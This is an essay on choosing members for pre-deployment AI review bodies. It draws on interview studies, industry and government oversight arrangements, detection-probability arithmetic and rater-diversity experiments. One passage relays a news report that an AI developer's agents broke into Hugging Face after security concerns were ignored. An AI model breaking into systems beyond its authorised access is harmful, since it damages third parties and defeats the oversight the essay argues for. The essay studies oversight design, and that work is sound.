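# Who should sit on pre-deployment review bodies for AI systems

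## What review bodies do before an AI system is released, and who sits on them now

A pre-deployment review body is a group that examines an AI system before release and either advises on the release or decides whether it goes ahead. Examples include a hospital committee that reviews a new diagnostic tool before any doctor uses it, and a panel of employees at a company that builds frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time), provided the panel sees the model before customers do. Release covers product launches and also less publicized events, such as a welfare office switching on a fraud detector it bought from a vendor. The welfare claimants did not choose the detector and may not hear of it.

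Some organisations give the whole job to one person. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 people who work with AI in companies, universities, government and nonprofits. Four of them described a single officer with the power to approve algorithms. Such an officer decides quickly, and everyone knows who is responsible. But interviewees said one person has too much work and too narrow a range of knowledge, and may have a conflict of interest, such as pay or shares that give the reviewer a stake in the outcome. A group whose members all know the same things would be slower than one officer and hardly better informed, so the concern about knowledge supports using a group only if its members know different things.

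That makes the choice of members the main question, and three terms help in discussing it. A technical member holds a seat because of skill in building, testing or securing AI systems. An affected group is the people whose lives the system changes, whether or not they use it. If a landlord buys a program that ranks tenants, the affected group is the tenants, not the landlord. An advocate speaks for an affected group, often from an organisation, but may not belong to the group. For example, a lawyer at a tenants' union who owns a house is an advocate for tenants but not a member of the affected group.

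### Finding faults, judging them, deciding

Suppose a city wants a language model to draft its decisions on housing benefit. Someone has to notice that the model treats a carer's irregular payments as undeclared income. Someone then has to judge how much that matters, including how many claimants receive such payments, what a wrong refusal does to them, and whether an appeal would correct it before the rent is due. Finally, someone has to decide whether the city starts using the model, waits, or starts using it with a clerk checking every refusal.

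The term "review" usually covers all three jobs, though each has different requirements. Finding the fault requires access to the system and knowledge of either how such models break or how carers get paid. Judging it requires numbers and some idea of what the harm is like for the person who bears it. Deciding requires authority, without which a reviewer can only give advice. Red-teaming, deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its faults, belongs entirely to the first job. Developers recruit red-teamers separately from committee members, and red-teamers normally have no say over the release.

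Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* relays a New York Times report about internal emails at OpenAI. According to that report, OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code and models. Executives had called for faster testing, and the company did not carry out adequate security checks. If the account is right, OpenAI already had people who could see the danger but could not control what it decided, so choosing better people to look for faults would probably have changed little.

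A list of members means little by itself. Whoever appoints a body also has to decide which of the three jobs it does, whether it sits inside or outside the developer, how members join and leave, whether its vote is binding, and where its money and information come from. Some of these choices involve trade-offs. For example, insiders can get information easily but management can dismiss them, while outsiders are freer to object but see mostly what the company gives them.

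### Committees inside companies

Frontier developers run review committees made up of their own staff. Google DeepMind has a Responsibility and Safety Council, which recommends whether work on a model should continue and under what conditions, and a separate AGI Safety Council for extreme risks from future systems. Microsoft's Aether Committee advises the company's leadership and has working groups on subjects such as fairness and reliability. Management appoints the members and can disband the committees. Their formal role is usually advisory, so whether one can stop a release depends on how willing executives are to take its advice.

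The interviews by Hadley and colleagues are a more useful source on membership than anything the frontier developers publish, although they date from July to September 2023 and mostly concern other kinds of organisation. Eight of the 17 interviewees worked somewhere with a board that reviewed algorithms. Hadley and colleagues withheld the organisations' names but recorded who sat on each board and what it could do.

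| Sector | Who sits on the board | Power over release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government | Privacy officers, researchers, industry and nonprofit representatives | None |
| Tech | At least one person with a technical background and one with a sociotechnical background (how people and technology interact) | None |
| Health | One-third from leadership, such as a lead data scientist, manager or director | Majority vote |
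| Health | People with expertise in ethics, privacy, security, law, operations and clinical care | Unanimous vote |
| Health | A regulatory expert, a biostatistician and an operational leader; others as needed, such as a health equity expert | Co-chairs decide |
| Health | Clinicians | None |
| Finance (two boards) | Model risk officers, who consult data scientists as needed | Consensus |

Five of the eight boards could reject an algorithm, but the government board and the tech board could not. All five were in health or finance, where regulators have long expected firms to check their own tools. Five boards relied on volunteers, and three made the work part of somebody's job. Two interviewees had more volunteers than they needed, but on another board reviews came in late because members put their main jobs first.

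According to the interviews, boards of 12 or more people split the work among subcommittees of three or four, so the people who review a particular system may not have the full range of expertise on the membership list. Two of the boards reviewed only documentation. Such a board can judge faults that the developer has written down, but it is badly placed to find new ones, whoever sits on it. The clinicians' board was also limited because it reviewed tools at developers' request.

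We don't know whether any of these line-ups works better than another. Hadley and colleagues rate review boards among the more effective ways for an organisation to govern its AI, but nearly every interviewee struggled to say what success would look like. One health board counted the problems it caught before deployment, while one finance board used the absence of public failures, which could also be due to luck. The interviewees were technical staff who build or check systems, so the rating doesn't include the views of people affected by those systems. Of the 17 interviewees, 13 named the tension with profit as a challenge.

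Hospitals and universities already have institutional review boards, which protect the human subjects of research. No interviewee thought these boards were sufficient for reviewing AI systems. Their remit is research, many data projects are exempt from their review, and they were not designed to monitor a system over years of use.

### Directors and hired auditors: the White House accord

In the United States, the main news of late 2026 concerns two other kinds of body, outside auditors and committees of company directors. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after a meeting with President Trump. According to Duball, the companies promise controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, enough power for the staff who oversee those controls, outside assessment, and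 an independent committee of directors to review progress reports. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the signatories (the White House now lists SpaceX in place of xAI). *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company then agreed that by 31 December 2026 it would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it would have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on directors is softer, since the companies "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" by 31 January to review compliance with the accord, according to the White House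 statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The directors have far more power than the other body. A company's board oversees its management and can replace the chief executive, so a determined committee with the full board behind it could hold back a model. But the committee's job under the accord is to check compliance with the accord, which it can do thoroughly without ever looking at a particular model before release. Shareholders normally elect directors, but at Anthropic an outside trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, holds a class of shares that lets it choose most of the board. Companies generally call a director "independent" if that person is not an executive and has no large business tie to the firm. An independent director may know nothing about machine learning or about the people the product could hurt.

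The auditor is even weaker. The company chooses the auditor and presumably pays it. The White House describes the auditor's task as monitoring model safety, which is closer to finding and judging faults than to making decisions. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and release several models before the first report.

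Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules about who may do the work, so the complaint deserves some skepticism. But it fits what the 2023 interviewees told Hadley and colleagues. Only the two from finance companies used an external audit. Four people said that nobody had defined an effective audit of an AI system, and one pointed out that an audit is useless if the company's lawyers use legal privilege to withhold the documents.

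### Government testing institutes

Britain has the AI Security Institute and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. Both test frontier models, often before release. Governments fill the senior posts. In September 2026, for example, the Cabinet Office announced Dr Jade Leung as vice-chair of the British institute (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Leung also became security adviser to the government's AI taskforce. The testers are mainly technical staff, who are hard to recruit. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026) calls talent the scarcest resource in the field, because expertise in scientifically sound testing of frontier models has increasingly moved into private companies.

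These institutes come closest to a purely technical review body with no commercial stake in the result. They find and assess faults but do not decide whether a system is released. As the Council on Foreign Relations points out, companies grant them access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. This gives the institutes a reason to stay on good terms with developers. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's approach to AI safety, including the lack of a legal right to model access, independent verification of safety claims, and a power to stop.

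A 2025 California law, Senate Bill 53, gives this kind of review a partial legal basis. As *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains, frontier companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies may check what the companies say. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The California law strengthens the outside check on a company's judgement but does not create a panel that must approve a model before release.

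### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

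Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan AI safety body, The Information reports*, says that the companies first wanted a federally supervised body, but that the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Their model is FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms, which the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. Without an equivalent supervisor, the Authority would copy only the self-regulatory part of that arrangement.

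Its planned tasks are to set standards for testing models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. Combined with the White House accord, the last task is awkward because developers would hire the auditors who check them, and a body the developers founded would decide which auditors are qualified. That may still be better than no certification, since a common standard would at least stop a company from seeking out the most lenient auditor.

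The working group has not settled whether the Authority would test models itself. Some members doubt that CAISI has the resources for the testing that frontier models now need, and would add further tests to the ones it runs, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which retells The Information's story for a Chinese financial news site. How the two bodies would divide the work is undecided. Whether the Authority could stop a release is also unclear, because the companies have not set out any enforcement powers. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a firmer proposal, under which companies would submit models up to thirty days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling in the United States.

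李 names people under discussion to run it as chief executive or chair. They include Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who led the White House science office under Biden; Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state; and the investor David Friedberg. The candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who founded the AI testing nonprofit METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. The group had not approached everyone on the list. The make-up of a board would matter more than these appointments and is a separate decision.

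FINRA is a precedent for funding a review body with industry money. The Council on Foreign Relations compares companies funding their own evaluators to bond issuers paying credit-rating agencies to rate their bonds before 2008. FINRA has some protection because public governors outnumber industry representatives on its board. Critics worry that the public members' interests may shift over the years until they are no longer an independent majority. This is one form of capture, in which a body's judgement gradually moves towards those it is meant to check. The Council would go further than FINRA and fund the writing of safety standards entirely with money from outside the industry.

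### Public agencies, and seats for affected groups

None of the bodies above, as their founders or members describe them, reserves a seat for an affected group, though a few come close. FINRA's public governors represent the public only in that they do not represent brokers, which is a much weaker connection than having lost money to one. The health board sometimes calls in a health equity expert, but that person has studied unequal treatment and takes part only when asked.

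The public-sector board that Hadley and colleagues describe comes closest to giving advocates a regular place. Nonprofit representatives, some of whom may well be advocates, sit on it with privacy officers, researchers and people from industry. Its members are volunteers who meet once a quarter. Of the eight boards discussed here, it is the most open to outsiders, but it is also one of the three with no power over the decision. One board is too few to generalise from to other public agencies.

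Apart from fairness, there is a practical objection to leaving affected people off review bodies. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that the public will not trust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear and ignores concerns about jobs, privacy and inequality. Even an excellent panel of security specialists may not test whether a system wrongly refuses people benefits, because nobody on it would think of that as the danger.

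European law approaches the matter from the side of the user organisation. The EU AI Act distinguishes providers, who develop AI systems, from deployers, who put them to use. Where its rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 27 obliges certain deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. The duty falls on public bodies, on private bodies that provide public services, and on firms that use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. The assessment has to describe:

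- the process in which the deployer will use the system, and for how long and how often;
- the categories of people and groups whom it is likely to affect, and the specific harms they risk;
- the arrangements for human oversight;
- what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain.

The deployer then notifies the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such products, of the result, but does not have to wait for approval. Article 27 requires the deployer to record who the affected groups are, which several of the boards above never had to do, but it does not specify who should write the assessment. The Act's preamble says that deployers could, where appropriate, involve representatives of those groups, independent experts and civil society organisations, but the operative text does not require this. An immigration office can therefore complete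 the assessment for a system that helps to examine asylum claims without showing it to any asylum seekers or their representatives.

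## Listing the failures and matching them to people who can spot them

The first step in appointing a review body is to list the failure modes, the specific ways in which the system can go wrong or do harm. The next is to work out what a person would need to know to notice each one, and only then to choose the members. If an organisation picks the people first, its panel can find only the kinds of problems its members happen to know about, which may have little to do with what is wrong with the system.

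In the city that wants a language model to draft its housing benefit decisions, an official can follow one claim from the application form to the appeal and write down what could go wrong at each point, and for whom. This should identify most of the obvious failures. But the list will miss whatever the official doesn't know about, so it makes sense to show it to caseworkers, claimants and a welfare lawyer before deciding who sits on the review body, and to check it against other people's lists.

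One such list has 24 types of AI risk. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate them in a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The types come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, whose compilers sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into seven domains:

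- discrimination and toxicity (3 types);
- privacy and security (2);
- misinformation (2);
- malicious actors and misuse (3), such as cyberattacks and fraud;
- human–computer interaction (2), such as relying on a system too much;
- socioeconomic and environmental harm (6), such as unemployment and the concentration of power;
- AI system safety, failures and limitations (6), such as dangerous capabilities.

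The list is more useful as a reminder than as a ranking. The experts were rating harm to the whole world over five years. They put competitive dynamics, meaning a race between developers or states, among the five most severe risks, but no panel will find that by examining one benefits model. They ranked overreliance 20th of the 24 risks for severity, yet a city whose clerks are supposed to check every refusal should put it near the top. Experts needed two years in a relevant job or three research contributions to take part, so having been subject to an automated decision did not count. Even so, they rated users and affected people as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk.

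Records of past incidents are another check on the list of failures. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) analysed 816 annotations of incidents from AIAAIC, a public database of AI incidents and controversies. Each annotation is one expert's reading of one incident, so some incidents count more than once. Harm to human rights and civil liberties had the highest counts, with 40 annotations for vulnerable groups and 39 for users. Physical harm had 22 and 14 respectively. Loss of autonomy fell mostly on users (29) and on artists and other content creators (15), while investors hardly appeared. These counts miss claimants who accept a wrong refusal and tell nobody. Still, they are a good reason to revisit the city's draft if it lists ten ways for the city to lose money and only one way for a tenant to lose a home.

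### Who can see which failure

The examples below are illustrative and all concern the housing benefit model.

| Where the failure shows | Example | What reveals it | Who is likely to know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code and data | A letter includes details from another claimant's file | Tests with planted records | Software or security engineer |
| Code and data | The accuracy figure comes from old cases with no self-employed claimants | Comparing the test cases with current claims | Data scientist |
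| Expert use | Caseworkers approve fluent drafts without opening the file | Watching caseworkers on a busy day | Caseworker, or a researcher who studies how people use software |
| Expert use | The draft applies the rule for a single tenant to a shared flat | Knowing how the rules treat unusual households | Experienced caseworker |
| Daily life | The model treats a carer's irregular payments as undeclared income | Knowing how and when carers get paid | Carer who claims the benefit |
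| Daily life | The appeal letter leaves unclear what to send, and where | Trying to act on the letter with rent due | Benefit recipient or advice worker |
| Law or procedure | A refusal gives no reason that a tribunal could examine | Knowing what a lawful decision must contain | Welfare lawyer |
| Law or procedure | The time limit for appeals runs out before some letters arrive | Comparing the deadline with real delivery times | Appeals clerk |

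The third column matters more than the fourth, because job titles are only a rough guide to what people know. An engineer who grew up in a family on benefits may see at once what is wrong with the letter.

Spotting some failures takes people from more than one row of the table. In the Dutch childcare benefits case, which Vei and colleagues cite, a risk prediction system wrongly determined that thousands of families were committing fraud. Each family knew that its own claim was honest, but could not tell from one letter how many others had received the same accusation. An analyst could have counted the accusations without knowing that they were false. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, by Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, gives a similar example from environmental reviews. A chemist knows how a toxin moves through groundwater, a clinician knows what it does to the body, and a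 developmental psychologist knows how exposed children learn. A review needs all three to connect the pollution it measures with the harm to a child.

### The chance that somebody notices

A simple formula shows what a change of members does. Suppose member i spots a particular fault with probability p_i, and members err independently, so that one member's miss does not make another's more likely. The panel misses the fault only if every member does. The probability that at least one member spots it is therefore

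1 − Π(1 − p_i)

where Π means multiplying the terms for all the members together.

In this hypothetical example with invented probabilities, an engineer has a 0.6 probability of spotting a data leak and a 0.05 probability of spotting an unusable appeal letter. For a benefit recipient, the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.5. Each engineer also has a 0.1 probability of spotting a rare security flaw, which recipients never spot.

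| Panel | Data leak | Appeal letter | Rare security flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five engineers | 99% | 23% | 41% |
| Four engineers, one recipient | 97% | 59% | 34% |
| Three engineers, two recipients | 94% | 79% | 27% |

The mixed panel's chance of catching the leak is 1 − (0.4³ × 0.98²), or 94%. Three engineers will probably find the leak, so replacing the other two lowers that chance by only five points, while the chance of catching the faulty letter rises by 56. The larger loss is on the security flaw, where the chance falls by 14 points. If the security flaw and the faulty letter are equally likely to occur, and we ignore the small loss on the leak, five engineers are the better panel only when the flaw would do more than about four times as much harm as the letter.

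It might well do that, for example if it exposed every claimant's bank details. But the city can deal with the flaw without removing the recipients. If the city replaces one of the three engineers with a security specialist who spots the flaw with probability 0.5 and is otherwise as good as the engineer, the chance of catching the flaw rises from 27% to about 60%, and the other two figures stay the same. "Technical member" and "affected person" are both too broad as categories for planning a panel.

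Nobody will know these probabilities exactly, but even a guess of "high", "low" or "almost none" for each person and each failure will show whether the table includes a failure that nobody on the panel is likely to spot.

The formula closely matched data from usability testing, a neighbouring field. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted it to 11 studies in which people tested or inspected computer interfaces, using one average probability that a person would find a given problem. That probability averaged 0.31 across the studies, at which five people would find 84% of the problems.

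That figure can mislead someone planning a panel, because an average doesn't show which faults are hard to find. Suppose each reviewer finds half of the faults with probability 0.6 and the other half with probability 0.02. The average is again 0.31, but five reviewers now find only 54% of the faults, because they mostly find the same easy ones. The city should therefore estimate the chances for each failure separately.

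Nielsen and Landauer also use the overlap between reviewers to estimate how many faults remain. If one reviewer finds ten faults on average and a pair finds 16 different ones, the estimated chance that one reviewer finds a given fault is 2 − 16/10, or 0.4, and the estimated total is 10/0.4, or 25. The pair has therefore missed about nine. These estimates vary widely with two or three reviewers and become reasonably tight with about six.

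### Why five similar members may count for little more than one

An estimate of this kind covers only the faults that such reviewers can see. One of the 11 studies concerned a telephone banking system with 16 known problems. The curves for the specialist evaluators reach all 16, but the curve for the non-specialists levels off at about 12, so by that curve, adding more non-specialists would not have found the rest.

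The assumption of independence is weak because people with the same training learn to look in the same places. Suppose that the engineers' training covers two-thirds of data leaks, and that each engineer finds any one of those with probability 0.9. They all miss the remaining third, which none of them has learned to look for. Each engineer still finds 60% of leaks, as before, but adding four more engineers raises the total by only seven percentage points, to 67%, instead of the 99% that the formula predicts.

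Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago. One proposal for reliable software was to have several teams write the same program separately, run all the versions and take the majority answer. This depends on the versions failing independently, an assumption Knight and Leveson examined in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) describes 27 versions that programmers at two universities wrote from one specification. Each version was extremely reliable, but several versions failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce these shared failures.

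Writing a program differs from reviewing one, so the effect may not be the same size on panels. Nielsen and Landauer's data suggest only a small correlation between what different people find. Still, the experiment is a reason to avoid superficial variety, such as choosing a fifth engineer from a different company who took the same courses as the other four. Among recipients, two single tenants who came through the same charity and both read official English easily may miss the same faults in the letter. A carer and someone who reads English as a second language would probably catch more between them.

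### The theorem that diversity beats ability

Some people make a much more general claim for mixed groups, usually citing Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). In their simulation, problem solvers looked for the highest value on a circle of 2,000 points with random values. Each solver had three step sizes and moved forward whenever one of them led to a higher value. When it got stuck, the next solver continued from there. Ten solvers picked at random reached 94.5 on average, against 92.6 for the ten best individual performers. The best performers had similar step sizes and tended to get stuck in the same places.

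The paper also has a theorem, which assumes that no solver always finds the best solution, that every other solution can be improved by at least one solver, and that one solver is individually the best. Under these assumptions, for some group sizes, a random group outperforms a group of the best individuals from a larger random draw.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson argues that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. It fails when two solutions have equal value, because a solver can then move between them without improving anything. Ruling out ties fixes this, but the proof then relies on groups so large that the random one contains every kind of solver, while the "best" one contains only copies of the top performer. Thompson gives an example with six solvers, comparing fifty random draws with the best fifty out of 10,000. The best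 fifty are all copies of one solver, so together they do no better than that solver alone. Since no employer chooses among copies of the same person, Thompson concludes that the theorem doesn't apply to hiring.

The simulation has held up better than the theorem. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated it 1,000 times, and the random group won 97.6% of the time. They object to the word "ability". With random values, a solver that does well on one problem does no better than others on the next, so the "best" solvers are the luckiest. When they made neighbouring points similar in value, so that skill carried over between problems, groups of experts typically beat the more diverse groups. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) presents a theorem in the same style, with revised assumptions,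 in which ability trumps diversity.

So the theorem is a poor argument for giving a benefit recipient a seat. Skill at finding data leaks presumably carries over from one system to the next, which is the condition under which the experts won. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* describes a similar split in earlier research, where ability tended to matter more in hard technical problems and diversity more in estimating quantities. If that pattern holds, the city should want the best security people for finding the flaw and a mixture of people for estimating how many claimants will give up on the letter. The argument for the recipient is the 0.5 in the example, if that figure is roughly right. Hong and Page wrote about differences in how people see and tackle a problem, which may or may not go with differences in background.

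### What the formula leaves out

The formula underrates a mixed panel when members find faults together, because it gives no credit for those faults. In *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, Barrett (2025) accepts that the theorem does not literally apply in realistic cases but thinks its "baton-passing" mechanism, in which one person carries on where another gets stuck, survives. For example, a recipient might report that the income in the letter is wrong, and an engineer might trace the error to a monthly average.

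It also leaves out false alarms, which accumulate as discoveries do. If each of five members has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a sound feature, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them will object. With 20 sound features, about eight would draw a false alarm. Somebody has to separate these from the real faults, and a panel that is often wrong gives managers an excuse to ignore it.

A fault that a panel spots may still go unfixed. The Alan Turing Institute's *Internal Review Boards* lists as a limitation that a board's recommendations may be ignored, particularly when they conflict with business objectives. Groups may also overlook information that only one member has. Suppose the city always acts on the engineers' warnings about the appeal letter but acts on each recipient's warning only 40% of the time. Each recipient's chance of getting the fault fixed falls from 50% to 20%,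 and the mixed panel's chance falls from 79% to 45%. Adding a third recipient would raise the panel's chance only to 56%.

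## Experiments on how changing the assessors changes the findings

The detection probabilities for the housing benefit panel are hypothetical. Several research teams have measured something close to them by giving the same material to different people and comparing what each group flags. Most of these studies use paid raters who score outputs one at a time, usually alone, so they don't test committees directly. They do show how much a review's result depends on who does it, at least for harms a person can see by looking at an output.

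### DIVE: 637 raters and 1,000 images

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, built a dataset called DIVE from 1,000 text prompts, each paired with a picture an image generator made from it. They recruited 637 raters in 30 groups, one for every combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnic categories (White, Black, Latinx, South Asian and East Asian). Each rater scored about 50 pairs from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), once for how harmful they found the pair and once for how harmful they thought other people would find it. About 32 raters scored each pair.

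The raters disagreed a lot. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.24, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The differences between groups were statistically significant but mostly small. The probability that a woman gave a higher personal harm score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, and 0.503 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest.

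The second question, about harm to others, narrowed the gaps. Black raters' scores for personal harm averaged 1.20 and White raters' 0.77, but their averages for harm to others were 1.35 and 1.15. White raters apparently knew of some objections that they didn't share. A review body can draw on this kind of knowledge at no cost by asking its members both questions.

Rastogi and colleagues then simulated an ordinary safety evaluation, in which three to five people rate each item and the developer averages their scores. For each pair, they drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, and checked whether only one of the two averages was above the threshold for "unsafe". They repeated this 100 times and kept the pairs on which the two averages disagreed in the same direction at least half the time.

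South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 pairs for bias that the remaining raters passed, or 5 to 6% of the 450 pairs in the bias category. White raters showed a weaker opposite pattern, passing 17 bias pairs that the others flagged. Women flagged 9 to 14 more pairs than men in each of the three categories (bias, violence and sexually explicit content) and flagged most of what men flagged.

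These counts are less reliable than the 100 repetitions make them look. Each pair had 32 ratings spread over five ethnic groups, so each group supplied only about six. Repeatedly drawing five of those six mostly selects the same people, so some of the 24 to 28 pairs may reflect the tastes of the few raters who happened to see them. Rastogi and colleagues also picked pairs that had divided earlier raters, taking them from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge to get unsafe pictures out of innocent-looking prompts. Ordinary outputs would probably split the groups less often. All the raters lived in the United States or Britain, spoke fluent English and had at least some education beyond school.

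### How raters trained in company policy compared

Before DIVE, five raters trained in safety policy had judged every picture in the challenge. By majority vote, they rated 24% of the DIVE pairs unsafe. Two automated safety classifiers, ShieldGemma and LlavaGuard, flagged 25% and 34% as unsafe. The policy raters and both classifiers agreed that 307 of the 450 bias pairs (68%) were safe, but agreed on this for only 38% of the explicit pairs and 35% of the violent ones. Rastogi and colleagues used the DIVE raters' most common score as the reference and found that the policy raters missed a larger share of the problems in the bias category than in the explicit or violent categories.

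The sample was biased against the policy raters, so this result is weaker evidence against policy training than it looks. It favoured pairs on which they had disagreed with each other, or on which they had overruled the person who submitted the picture as unsafe. In the whole challenge, going by the counts that Rastogi and colleagues give, a majority of policy raters called about 53% of the pairs unsafe. The policy raters were also answering a different question, since a picture can offend many people without breaking a written rule. Nobody recorded their demographics, so the study can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of who they were.

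The difference between categories is harder to explain away. A policy can describe nudity or blood fairly completely, but whether a picture of "a group of typical scientists" (one of the prompts) is biased depends on who is in it and what the viewer knows. If a company's trained reviewers tend to miss one kind of problem, it is probably bias.

### Raters from different cultures

A developer that sells worldwide needs to know what raters from two rich countries miss. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) screened 1,062 records and found only eight safety datasets that reported both raters' demographics and where the raters came from. They assigned raters to a culture by country, using the Inglehart–Welzel map. The map uses the World Values Survey to place countries on two scales, one from traditional to secular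 values and the other from emphasizing survival to emphasizing self-expression. The two scales divide countries into four quadrants.

Saakyan and colleagues counted an item as culturally sensitive if exactly one quadrant would probably call it unsafe. For each quadrant q, they estimated H_q, the probability that a majority of people there would object, given the ratings so far. The item's score for that quadrant is

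S_q = H_q × Π(1 − H_r)

where the product covers every other quadrant r with at least three usable ratings. An item counts if S_q is above 0.5.

One item was an angry post about how slow the Roman Catholic Church was to "wise up". None of the eight raters from secular, self-expressive countries found it offensive, while all five from traditional, self-expressive countries did. Under Saakyan and colleagues' starting assumption that every level of objection is equally likely, H is 0.002 for the first group and 0.98 for the second. With only those two groups, the score is about 0.98. A team of raters from the first group would have passed the post with no sign of a problem.

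| Dataset | What people rated | Items compared | Culturally sensitive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DIVE | Generated images | 887 | 13.9% |
| DICES-990 | Chatbot conversations | 990 | 13.1% |
| CREHate | Toxic text | 1,562 | 11.1% |
| D3 | Offensive text | 4,453 | 10.9% |
| Severity | Types of harmful content | 66 | 3.0% |

Another dataset had only nine usable items, and two could not be used for the comparison. The overall figure is roughly 10%, but it falls to about 3% if only items scoring above 0.7 count.

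Even the stricter threshold is not very strict, since the score reaches 0.88 if three raters in one quadrant all object and none of three raters in one other quadrant do. On graded scales, Saakyan and colleagues usually treated any score above the lowest as a vote for "unsafe", which also raises the count. They describe the results as a rough estimate. For planning, 3% seems more sensible than 10%, and it would still mean 30,000 answers a day for a system that produces a million.

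### Why a demographic category is a weak guide to a person

The same study has a result that points the other way. Some raters are stricter overall than others, and Saakyan and colleagues measured how much of that variation they could explain. Their model treats each rating as the sum of a general average, the severity of the item, the strictness of the rater, and noise. Adding age, gender and (where available) ethnicity reduced the unexplained variation between raters by 5.25% on average across the eight datasets. Adding culture instead reduced it by 5.08%. Adding culture to a model that already included demographics improved its predictions in six of the eight datasets.

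About 95% of the variation in strictness is between people in the same category, so two people from the same category typically differ by only about 2.5% less than two people picked at random. DIVE found young Black raters stricter on average, but a city that appoints a young Black woman to its panel for that reason has learned almost nothing about how strict she will be.

DIVE similarly found that Black raters in the youngest age band were the most cohesive of the groups defined by age and ethnicity. Their agreement with one another was 0.33, compared with 0.24 between them and everyone else. The group is therefore distinctive, but 0.33 is low enough that one member is a poor substitute for the others.

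The 5% figure measures only general strictness. Two groups can be equally strict on average and still object to different items, as happened with the post about the Church. Category can therefore matter a good deal for a particular failure even when it hardly affects a person's overall judgement. Anyone using category to choose members should first be able to name the failure that people in that category are more likely to notice.

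The city could also choose panel members more directly, by giving each candidate twenty draft letters, some with known faults, and comparing what they find. Saakyan and colleagues cite earlier work in which a rater's own habits and moral values predicted safety ratings better than demographics did. They note that collecting such information is expensive for large rater pools, but it is cheap for a panel of eight. The city could still check that the eight people chosen don't all have the same background.

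### Language models as stand-in raters

If recruiting people from all four quadrants is slow, a developer may want to use a language model in their place. Saakyan and colleagues tested this with four models on three text datasets. They trained two of the models on examples and instructed the other two, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, to answer as raters from each quadrant would. On two datasets, the models did better than always answering "unsafe", but they did not do so consistently on D3, the only dataset with ratings from all four quadrants.

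Rastogi and colleagues had tried something similar with a small model on the DIVE images. Telling it which demographic group to represent raised the correlation between its scores and that group's scores from 0.02 to 0.23, which is still low. All the models in these tests were small, and the strongest models may do better. Until someone shows that they do, being able to simulate a carer doesn't justify leaving real carers out.

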